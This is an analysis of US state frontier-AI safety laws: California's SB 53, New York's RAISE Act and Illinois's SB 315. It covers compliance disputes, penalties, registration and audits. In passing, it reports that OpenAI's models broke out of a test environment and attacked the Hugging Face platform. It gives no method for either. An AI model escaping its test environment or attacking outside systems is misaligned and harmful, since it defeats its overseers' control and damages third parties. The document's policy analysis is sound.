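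OpenAI called the interpretation wrong but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). It had tried to clarify in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The dispute shows a difficulty with enforcing rules that companies write for themselves. SB 53 exempts reasonable, good-faith statements from its ban on misleading statements, but it has no such exemption for failing to follow a framework, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI's ambiguous sentence meant. If the safety report changed the rule rather than explaining it, OpenAI may have had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

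In September, the Midas Project made a broader accusation, claiming that OpenAI had violated the law at least three times during the year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. All three came after the Frontier Governance Framework, which has risk tiers, but their system cards assign no tiers and contain no sections matching the framework's four risk categories.

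OpenAI had instead rated the models under its Preparedness Framework. Astra received the framework's highest cybersecurity rating, "critical", which is for models that can carry out advanced cyberattacks on their own. But the Midas Project pointed out that the framework has no loss-of-control category, so the public received no rating for the danger that OpenAI's models had shown in July, when they broke out of a test environment. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that companies choose the rules but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through".

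OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements. It had described the two documents similarly when it published the newer one.

OpenAI has a case for leaving risk tiers out of its transparency reports. It never explicitly promised to publish a tier for every model. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that its loss-of-control tiers remain exploratory except for risks from AI improving itself. But it also wrote that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their framework, including the results, and OpenAI has designated the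 Frontier Governance Framework as that framework. If OpenAI assessed the tiers, its reports look incomplete without them, and if it didn't, it seems not to have followed its framework.

The accusation is fairly strong on loss of control, because California's definition of catastrophic risk includes it, and weaker on manipulation, which the definition omits. If a court found one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

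Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. But the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law contained no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year has mostly confirmed this. A nonprofit compared a company's public promises with its public reports, and journalists publicized the mismatch. Such a comparison can reveal a missing section in a system card, but it can't establish whether a test the card describes was sound,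 or whether the company ran it.

### Whether state differences caused the failures

Neither dispute involved differences between state laws. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, and the Midas Project was comparing OpenAI's conduct with OpenAI's own promises.

Regulation did contribute to the September dispute in another way. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework because California and the EU required such a document. It kept the voluntary Preparedness Framework for its own decisions, explaining that this policy might define catastrophic risk differently and didn't depend on the legal computing thresholds. OpenAI then had two scales for rating the same model and published results on only one. Using a single framework for both purposes would avoid this mismatch, but it would also make all of a developer's voluntary promises enforceable.

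California can penalize a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI's framework includes commitments it made for the EU. California's attorney general might therefore try to enforce a promise about manipulation, which California doesn't require. OpenAI could answer that the statute defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so the law doesn't cover anything else in the document. Nobody has tested this in court. If the attorney general's reading prevailed, a single document for every jurisdiction would be easy to write but would extend the strictest jurisdiction's promises to the others, so developers might return to separate documents.

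### What California still has to decide

Much of SB 53's effect will depend on choices the state has only begun to make. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a response to a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early and may leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

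The report identifies several unsettled choices, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. If California had expected frameworks to specify which ratings a company would publish for each release, there would have been much less to argue about in OpenAI's case. More detailed requirements would also give states more to disagree on. If California required ratings on one scale and New York on another, developers would have to report both but could still sell the same model in both states.

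The Carnegie group also wants California to strengthen the outside evaluation of AI systems, so that the state doesn't have to rely only on the companies' word. The group's members know the subject closely, and their report is not an outsider's assessment of the law, though this doesn't discredit its recommendations. Michael Chen, one of the writers, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Another writer has since joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.

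More evidence should come in 2027. Starting January 1 of that year, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce annual reports on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general to produce them on whistleblower reports. Both will be anonymized and aggregated, so they may show how often problems occur but not at which companies.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its models hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On November 18 the state released what *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Mandatory standards would be a bigger change than another reporting duty, because a developer can currently comply with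 SB 53 by writing down what it does nationally and sticking to it. If California prescribed a particular safeguard, the developer would have to either adopt it nationwide or configure its service differently for Californians.

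## New York's RAISE Act and its rewriting to match California's law

SB 53 lets each developer write the safety rules that bind it, so it is unlikely to force any developer to make different versions of a model for different states. New York's legislature first passed a bill that could have done so. It approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on June 12, 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The Senate vote was 58 to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. Nine months later the state replaced the whole text with one modeled on California's.

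### The ban on deployment

The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could also ask a court for an injunction. The injunction was the more serious threat, because a developer that had spent $100 million training a model might pay a $10 million fine and keep deploying it, but couldn't ignore a court order.

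The idea of banning unreasonable risk came from California. Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, had originally contained the same prohibition. Gluck classifies the ban as "strict liability", which normally means liability regardless of fault. But a ban on *unreasonable* risk is closer to negligence, because a developer that had taken sensible precautions would have had a defense.

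Suppose a developer had released a model nationally, and New York's attorney general had concluded that its filters against questions about biological weapons were too weak. If the developer had agreed, it would have strengthened the filters for all users, and New York would have raised the standard for the whole country. If the developer had disagreed and lost in court, it would have had to strengthen the filters anyway, withdraw the model everywhere, or stop offering it in New York.

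Applying a stricter filter only to New Yorkers might not have satisfied the bill, which regulated the deployment of a model and counted harm wherever it occurred. If someone in Ohio had got past the weaker filter and caused a hundred deaths there, the model would still have been one that the company deployed partly in New York. The developer could have argued that only its New York deployment counted, because New York courts usually presume that a state law applies only within the state unless its text clearly goes further. Relying on that argument would have been risky with an injunction at stake.

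Blocking New York would have been a surer way to avoid the bill, which applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. About 6% of Americans live there, so a developer that thought its model was safe would have lost far fewer customers by blocking New York than by withdrawing the model nationally. But it would have struggled to explain why a model that a court had found too dangerous for New York was still available in New Jersey. ChoicePoint drew objections from people elsewhere when it warned the residents of only one state.

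Turning away customers would also not have been enough for a company with staff in New York, because the bill's definition of deployment included a developer's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Engineers in Manhattan who used an unreleased model to write ordinary business software would have been deploying it.

The ban would probably have mattered rarely, because developers normally have their own reasons to withhold a model they consider unreasonably dangerous. It would have had an effect only when the state judged the risk more severely than the company did. The bill also held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by a human user only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the user's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could have prevented the harm.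 But the bill set no test for when a risk became unreasonable. Developers could not have known in advance which models it banned, and a cautious one might have withheld a model that the state would have accepted.

### A signature with conditions

The legislature sent the bill to Governor Kathy Hochul on December 9, 2025, and she signed it ten days later. In her approval memo, quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected that the bill dealt with large-scale models "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Polk, another law firm, she signed on condition that the legislature pass already agreed amendments to bring the act closer to SB 53. New York governors often approve bills this way, and the legislature passes the changes, called chapter amendments, in its next session.

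The text that Hochul signed on December 19 therefore still contained the deployment ban. The sponsors' announcement that day, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), described the agreed version instead. This helps explain why accounts of the act conflict. Some law-firm summaries still give the repealed thresholds of 100 deaths and $100 million in computing costs.

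State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the act with Assemblymember Alex Bores, introduced the replacement in January, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026. The new law, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), repealed the entire earlier article and moved the start date to January 1, 2027. By its own terms, the original act took effect on the ninetieth day after it was signed, which was March 19. New York therefore seems to have had a ban on unreasonably risky frontier models for eight days, though there is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

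| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Text signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Illegal only if it breaks the developer's own framework |
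| Test results | Developer keeps records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Developer publishes summaries |
| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Usually not reportable |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The new text is broader than the original bill in some ways. It sets a lower threshold for deaths, adds models that escape their developer's control to the listed dangers, and gives basic duties to frontier developers too small to count as large. But it drops a clause that extended the original bill to some cheaper models by covering any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million.

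New York's most important change was to give up the power to decide for itself that a model was too dangerous to release. Developers must now publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which replaces the "safety and security protocol" in the original bill. A practitioner quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* called the two documents conceptually similar. But the protocol had to describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, and the original bill also banned the release of models that were too dangerous. The framework has to describe what the developer does, and the act sets no minimum level of safety.

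The rewritten act also drops the power to seek an injunction. *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026), a later edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's chart, still lists injunctions among the remedies, but S. 8828 provides only for civil penalties. The attorney general may still be able to seek an injunction under New York's Executive Law, which allows one against a business that repeatedly breaks the law, because the act leaves remedies under other laws intact. California's attorney general likewise relied on older, general statutes in suing OpenAI in November.

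### Who wanted the laws to match

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so developers can use one set of documents for both. OpenAI has since endorsed the states' common approach as the foundation of a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The company calls this "reverse federalism" because the states would be setting a national rule that Congress has not.

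Gounardes and Bores said that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions of dollars trying to kill the bill or water it down. The sponsors still presented the outcome as a victory and emphasized the provisions that went beyond California's. Their opponents had not stopped the act, but it had lost its deployment ban and its maximum fines had fallen by 90 percent. According to MultiState, advocates had also pushed for mandatory outside audits, but the requirement survived in neither California's law nor New York's.

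Matching California's law also had a political advantage. The same month Hochul signed the original act, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and creating a task force to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with it. One of the main arguments against state laws is that companies can't cope with fifty different ones, and that argument is harder to make against a New York law that mostly copies California's.

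Matching California's law has not satisfied the White House. In September 2026, six months after the rewriting, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) quoted an official who still warned of a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" and added that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". The second complaint would remain even if every state copied California exactly, because developers would have one rule to follow but California's legislators would have written it for the whole country.

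### What New York still does differently

Other lawyers put more weight on the provisions that the amendments did not change. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls some of them "a marked departure" from California's. These provisions concern paperwork, money and enforcement, and none affects how a model behaves.

The biggest addition is a registration requirement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The statement must list every name the developer does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and each of its New York offices, and three contacts for officials. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner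 if the model changes owners or other details change materially.

The statement must also disclose who owns the company. A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, or did at any point in the previous five years, while a company with a publicly traded parent lists only owners of 50% or more. A private laboratory may have to name several venture capital funds, while a laboratory inside a large listed company may have nobody to name. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. The act keeps their contact details off that list but has no such rule for their owners, so DFS may be able to publish those too.

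A company that doesn't register, or doesn't correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The attorney general could probably also sue, since the act allows penalties for failing to transmit a required document. The registration requirement is the only ban on deployment left in the act, and a developer can comply by submitting a form and paying a bill.

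DFS charges large developers for the cost of running the office, including indirect expenses, in "pro rata" shares, but the act doesn't define the basis for those shares. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies registered, equal shares would be $1 million each. If shares were based on revenue, the biggest companies would pay most of the total. California charges developers no comparable fee.

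New York's act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's maximum stays at $1 million per violation. Once New York's act takes effect, three violations like those the Midas Project alleged against OpenAI could bring fines of up to $7 million there, compared with $3 million in California. That is still little for a company of OpenAI's size, but a regulator that has recorded a first violation can threaten a larger fine for the next.

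New York has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower chapter, so an AI company's employee in New York who reports a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Developers that also fall under California's law must run an anonymous reporting channel there anyway, and can easily open it to staff in New York. A company that wants one policy will follow California's, which remains stricter on this point.

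A single document or process can satisfy both states where the differences are small, as with New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. New York, unlike California, requires a developer to get its office's agreement before sending summaries of internal risk assessments less often than every three months. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference, which seems right, but "in detail" could matter. A framework that promised only to consult outside experts "where appropriate" might satisfy California but be too vague for New York. Because each developer publishes one framework for the whole country, it would have to make that framework more specific nationwide.

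Section 1429 has the most potential to make the two laws diverge again. It allows the office to adopt rules to implement the act and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It mentions information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending frameworks to the office. SB 53 gives California's agencies no comparable power.

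The office's new power does not appear to extend to the models themselves. The office could require developers to report more, but section 1429 gives it no clear authority to prescribe a safeguard or forbid a release, and a court would probably strike down a rule that brought back the 2025 ban. Reporting rules can still create technical work, because a developer required to publish the results of a particular test would have to run that test. The developer would need to run it only once per model, however, and could publish the results everywhere.

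### Registration and enforcement begin

Hochul had announced the new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in her State of the State address at the beginning of 2026. In September, she announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. Gilman was formerly head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. DFS technology and cybersecurity staff had already been preparing for the act, and more full-time staff were due to join in the following months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

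EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10 and that large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. DFS does not appear to have proposed any additional reporting duties under section 1429. But Davis Wright Tremaine expects the department to be ambitious, because it has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

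On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET) to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit will also help other investigators in the office and develop policy proposals. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it, and the office was still hiring at the time. DIGIT can impose penalties, after a hearing, for registration failures and unpaid fees, while the attorney general must go to court over missing reports, misleading statements and failures to follow frameworks. In September, James's office had publicized a portal where tech workers could report dangerous or potentially illegal AI development. The portal partly makes up for the missing whistleblower chapter, but it doesn't protect workers from dismissal.

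New York will therefore have specialist staff to read what developers file. In California's first year, by comparison, a nonprofit made the best-known accusations. The New York office can share incident reports and internal risk summaries with other government bodies, and these documents stay exempt from the state's public records law. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending them to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. States without a frontier AI law could then learn about a dangerous incident from New York's filings without imposing new duties on developers.

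Hochul said in September that the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", and WRFA reported that she would explore ways to build on the act. A kill switch would almost certainly require new legislation, because it is neither a report nor a publication. Newsom has made similar proposals in California. Requiring one would still not force a developer to make separate models for different states, since the company could build a single shutdown mechanism for the whole service. Disputes over who may order a shutdown, and whether one state's order would shut the model down for the entire country, would be much harder to settle.

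### Whether a developer could escape by leaving

Like the 2025 bill, Section 1425 limits the act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A developer could therefore avoid the act for a particular model by keeping that model entirely out of the state. In theory, it could keep selling New Yorkers last year's model while releasing the new one in the rest of the country.

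To keep a model out of New York, a developer would have to block New York addresses on its website and make sure that no copy ran on servers in the state. It would also have to move any work on the model elsewhere, even that of a single researcher who helped train it from Manhattan. The act doesn't define "operating", so officials might argue that a model operates in New York when a bank's employees there use it through software from a company in Texas. To be safe, the developer would have to forbid its business customers from providing the model to New Yorkers, and check that they complied.

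A developer that publishes its model weights has even less chance of avoiding the act, because New Yorkers can download and run the weights and the developer can't take them back. It could try to exclude New Yorkers in its license, but it's unclear whether that would put the model outside the act.

Leaving New York would also spare a developer very little. The developer would avoid registration, the fees, the higher fines and whatever DIGIT adds later, but SB 53 would still require the framework, the transparency reports and the incident reports, because it applies without any activity in New York. A company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, all of it American and spread evenly by population, would earn about $30 million a year in New York, ten times the largest fine for a repeat violation under the present act. Under the 2025 bill, one repeat violation could have cost the same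 $30 million, and an injunction could have stopped the company's sales of the model altogether. Leaving might then have been rational, at least for a company of that size with no staff in the state. No developer is known to have announced that it will leave New York to avoid the present act.

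## Illinois's annual audit requirement

Illinois adopted the outside audit requirement that California and New York left out of their frontier laws. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

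Most of the act repeats the other two laws. The enrolled text, the version the Illinois legislature sent to the governor, keeps the shared definitions and the ten framework topics. It also keeps the scale of fines and the registration statement, both from New York's law, though developers must renew the statement every year.

The act requires risk summaries to be machine-readable so that claims about models are easier to verify, but it doesn't define the format. If companies published test results as structured data, researchers could load results from several companies into one spreadsheet. Scanned pages wouldn't make verification easier, and ordinary PDFs would help more than scans but less than structured data.

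Illinois improves on the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 by amending its general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith. An engineer who noticed and reported a skipped safety test would probably fall outside SB 53's protections, but the Illinois amendment would protect the same engineer in a Chicago office. Davis Wright Tremaine credits Illinois with adding an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates, but SB 53 already requires both.

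SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, the default under Illinois law for bills that pass before June and name no other date. It postpones only the framework and the audit to January 1, 2028, so transparency reports, incident reports, registration and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use appear to start in 2027. The delay makes little difference to a developer that already has a framework for California.

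### What the auditor checks

The auditor examines compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, its yearly review, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor looks at them only where the framework includes commitments about them. The auditor mostly checks whether the developer did what it said it would do. Crowell & Moring describe the audit more broadly than the text does, as an examination of model risks and mitigations.

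Suppose a company's framework promises that two outside teams will try to break the safeguards of any model that could help make a biological weapon before the model is released. The auditor would ask for both teams' reports and compare their dates with the release date. If only one team had finished before release, the auditor would have to describe the deviation, explain the company's reasons and recommend improvements. If the framework had promised only one team, the same testing would have met the commitment.

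Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the bill. A developer could follow its own framework exactly, he told Capitol News Illinois, and "it's still a risky thing to have out in the world." As a next step, he wants outside evaluators to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release.

Besides checking whether a company kept its promises, the auditor must report a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to carry out the framework and given them enough power to do so. An auditor could find that a company kept every promise but that its head of safety had no authority to delay a launch.

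The September dispute over OpenAI's system cards shows what an audit could add to SB 53. The Midas Project could see that the cards assigned no risk tiers, but not whether OpenAI had assessed the tiers privately. An auditor could have found out, because the Illinois act entitles auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. This is the verification missing from the "trust but verify" approach that Ziosi and colleagues describe in California. However, the answer might have come a year late, and the auditor would have had to decide only whether OpenAI had "substantially complied", a standard that leaves room for ambiguous wording.

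To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, a developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to support a finding that the developer disputes. The act has no procedure for settling disagreements over access, but the auditor must describe the information it reviewed and could use that description to record what the developer withheld.

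The developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act, and to the attorney general. The developer may redact the report for the same reasons as other published documents, such as to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, and must explain each redaction as far as those reasons allow.

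The act gives state officials access to the report on request, but "with redactions". It also exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. Unless the company volunteers the full version, the attorney general may need a lawsuit or an investigation to get it.

### An Illinois audit of a national model

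Like California's law, the Illinois act requires a framework that covers the developer's frontier models wherever people use them. The auditor in the example above would therefore be checking tests of the same weights that customers use in all fifty states. It couldn't limit its work to Illinois, because the company has no separate model, tests or release decision for that state.

If an Illinois auditor found that a developer had broken its framework, the attorneys general of California and New York could also read the published report and sue under their own laws. A first violation could cost the developer up to $1 million in each of the three states, although each state would have to prove its case in court.

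The audit therefore gives developers another reason to keep their promises vague. The auditor has no duty to check the separate voluntary policies of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers of the first reports will need to look at what the company promised as well as whether it passed.

Under the act's text alone, a company that blocked every Illinois customer would not have to register or pay the registration fee, because those requirements depend on activity in the state. It would still have to undergo the audit, because section 10 has no such limit. However, a court might well refuse to apply the act to a company with no business in Illinois.

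### Who can audit, and what it might cost

The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, that phrase refers to a detailed body of professional rules, but frontier AI safety has nothing comparable. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* identifies only one generally recognized framework, the voluntary risk-management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023 and is updating.

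Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit before a legislative committee in May, saying that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The objection would be stronger if the act required auditors to judge whether a model is safe. Checking whether a company ran a test before a certain date is not very subjective. Deciding whether it consulted experts "where appropriate" is subjective, but companies can fix that by writing clearer frameworks.

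Auditors must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Accounting firms can trace records and test internal controls but would have to bring in people who understand red-teaming, while groups that evaluate AI models would have to bring in people with auditing skills. Because the act accepts contractors, the two seem most likely to form partnerships, though a firm that has never worked with frontier safety experts might not qualify.

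Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether an accounting firm may audit a company if it resells that company's models to clients, or if its staff pension fund holds the company's shares. A strict reading could exclude many of the large accounting firms. Developers may pay their auditors but can't make the payment depend on the result.

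Developers can choose their auditor and replace it the following year. The Transparency Coalition, which contributed to the Illinois bill's wording, compares the new auditors with accounting firms, which risk their reputations on every company they approve. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But Enron's investors had already lost their money by then, which shows the weakness of relying on reputation.

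California may decide who can perform Illinois's audits. California's SB 813, from 2026, directs a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for organizations that verify AI systems. AB 1405, from the same year, creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. An auditor inspecting records at a San Francisco laboratory would probably need to register there, even if only Illinois required the audit. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. A developer could satisfy all of these rules by hiring a firm that every state accepts, but few firms might qualify.

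No developer has yet bought an audit under the act, so any price estimate is a guess. Ten people working full time for twelve weeks at $400 an hour would cost $1.92 million. That is a little under 0.4% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Such an audit would also cost more than the maximum fine for a first failure to hire an auditor. A company that considered only this year's costs might skip it, but the next failure could bring a $3 million fine, and anyone could see that the report was missing.

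### Two years of filings for one developer

Suppose a San Francisco developer earns $2 billion a year and already complies with SB 53. It releases a new frontier model every May, reviews its framework every December, and summarizes the risks of using its models internally every quarter. It registers in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027, and hires its first auditor in March 2028. It has no critical safety incidents and does not change ownership.

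| Date | What the developer does | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Files ownership and contact statements | New York's financial services department; Illinois's emergency agency |
| Every quarter, 2027 | Summarizes catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's department; Illinois's agency |
| May 2027 | Publishes a transparency report for its new model | The public |
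| December 2027 | Reviews its framework and publishes any material change within 30 days | The public |
| January 1, 2028 | Renews its statement; its framework now binds it in Illinois too | Illinois's agency |
| Every quarter, 2028 | Summarizes catastrophic risk from internal use | The same three offices |
| May 2028 | Publishes a transparency report for its next model | The public |
| By October 15, 2028 | Publishes the audit summary and redacted report, having received the report on September 15 | The public; Illinois's agency and attorney general |
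| December 2028 | Reviews its framework again | The public |
| January 1, 2029 | Renews both statements | New York's department; Illinois's agency |

The developer sends 14 filings to state offices in 2027. Twelve are copies of four internal-use summaries, each sent to three offices. The other two are ownership statements, which are nearly the same except that each state asks for the addresses of local offices. In 2028 it sends 15, made up of twelve copies of four summaries, one renewal and two copies of the audit report. New York and Illinois also each charge it for a share of their administrative costs, and Illinois can add any deficit from earlier years.

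Besides the bans on misleading statements and retaliation, the three laws give this company eight recurring or standing duties. A single framework, transparency report and anonymous whistleblower channel can satisfy every state that requires them. The company has to handle internal-use summaries, incident reports, ownership statements and fees separately for each state that requires them. The eighth duty is the audit, which only Illinois requires.

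The audit date is less certain than the table suggests. The act requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor beginning on January 1, 2028, but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company that hired an auditor in December 2028 could argue that it had complied, and the public might not see its first report until well into 2029. An auditor who starts in January 2028, however, would have hardly any Illinois compliance to examine.

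Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, an alert from the law firm Skadden, suggest a trial audit before the requirement begins. The hypothetical developer could hold one in the fall of 2027, keep the result private, and fix its procedures before the December review. It might also use the trial to find and remove promises that it would struggle to prove it has kept. Crowell & Moring recommends a single compliance program for all three states, built around the strictest deadlines. The calendar supports this, since only the last step, sending documents to different offices, differs much by state.

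### Who wanted the audit, and a rival bill

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The large developers preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state laws. But Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could lead by "advancing aligned frameworks" and help create a de facto national direction. OpenAI later called SB 315 one of the strongest frontier safety laws in the country.

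OpenAI's support fits its federal strategy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint, published by OpenAI on June 2, 2026, that would write the three states' laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The more closely the state laws match, the easier it is to present them to Congress as a finished draft. OpenAI may also have found the audit a modest burden. Either motive is compatible with sincere support, but backing a state law while asking Congress to replace it isn't an endorsement of permanent state regulation.

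Crowell & Moring cites OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework as a further sign that the industry is adapting. OpenAI published the framework on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, and the firm calls it a voluntary document designed to align with the three states. The timing suggests a link to the bill, but SB 53 already required OpenAI to have such a framework. The document is therefore better evidence that Illinois copied requirements OpenAI already had to follow than that Illinois changed OpenAI's practice.

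Illinois legislators also had a very different bill before them, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which did not require an audit. As introduced, it would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if the developer had published and followed a safety protocol and published a transparency report.

The bill protected developers from liability only for the worst disasters. It defined critical harm much as New York's original bill had, with the same thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. If someone had used a model to make a nerve agent that killed 120 people in Peoria, a developer that had met the bill's paperwork requirements would have owed the victims' families nothing, even if they could prove it had been careless in testing its filters. If the attack had killed 60 people and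 injured nobody else, the shield wouldn't have applied and the families could have sued for negligence.

SB 3444 addressed differing state laws by treating a developer as complying if it complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework. A developer that followed SB 53 could have relied on that in Illinois without filing anything twice. Developers could also have qualified for the shield by promising to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or by agreeing to give a federal agency access to their models for testing. The act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

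A state that offers this kind of deemed compliance gives up some control over its own rule. If California had weakened its law while keeping it substantially similar, Illinois would have accepted the weaker version without a vote. SB 315 extends deemed compliance only to federal standards that officials designate and that require comparable audits. This keeps control of the rule in Illinois but results in the duplicate filing shown in the table.

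### Whether three states make a national standard

According to Dougherty, Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the American population but roughly 40% of the AI market, and conclude that the three laws are effectively a national standard. The 40% figure is hard to interpret because "market" could mean customers' spending, usage, or the companies themselves, many of which are in California.

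A developer with $1 billion in annual American sales would lose $400 million a year by leaving the three states if the lawmakers are right, and $200 million if sales follow population. Either loss is far greater than the fines or the likely cost of an audit. Market size explains why developers won't leave those states, but not why they follow the rules for customers in Ohio too. They do that because the laws concern company-wide documents and practices, which don't differ from state to state.

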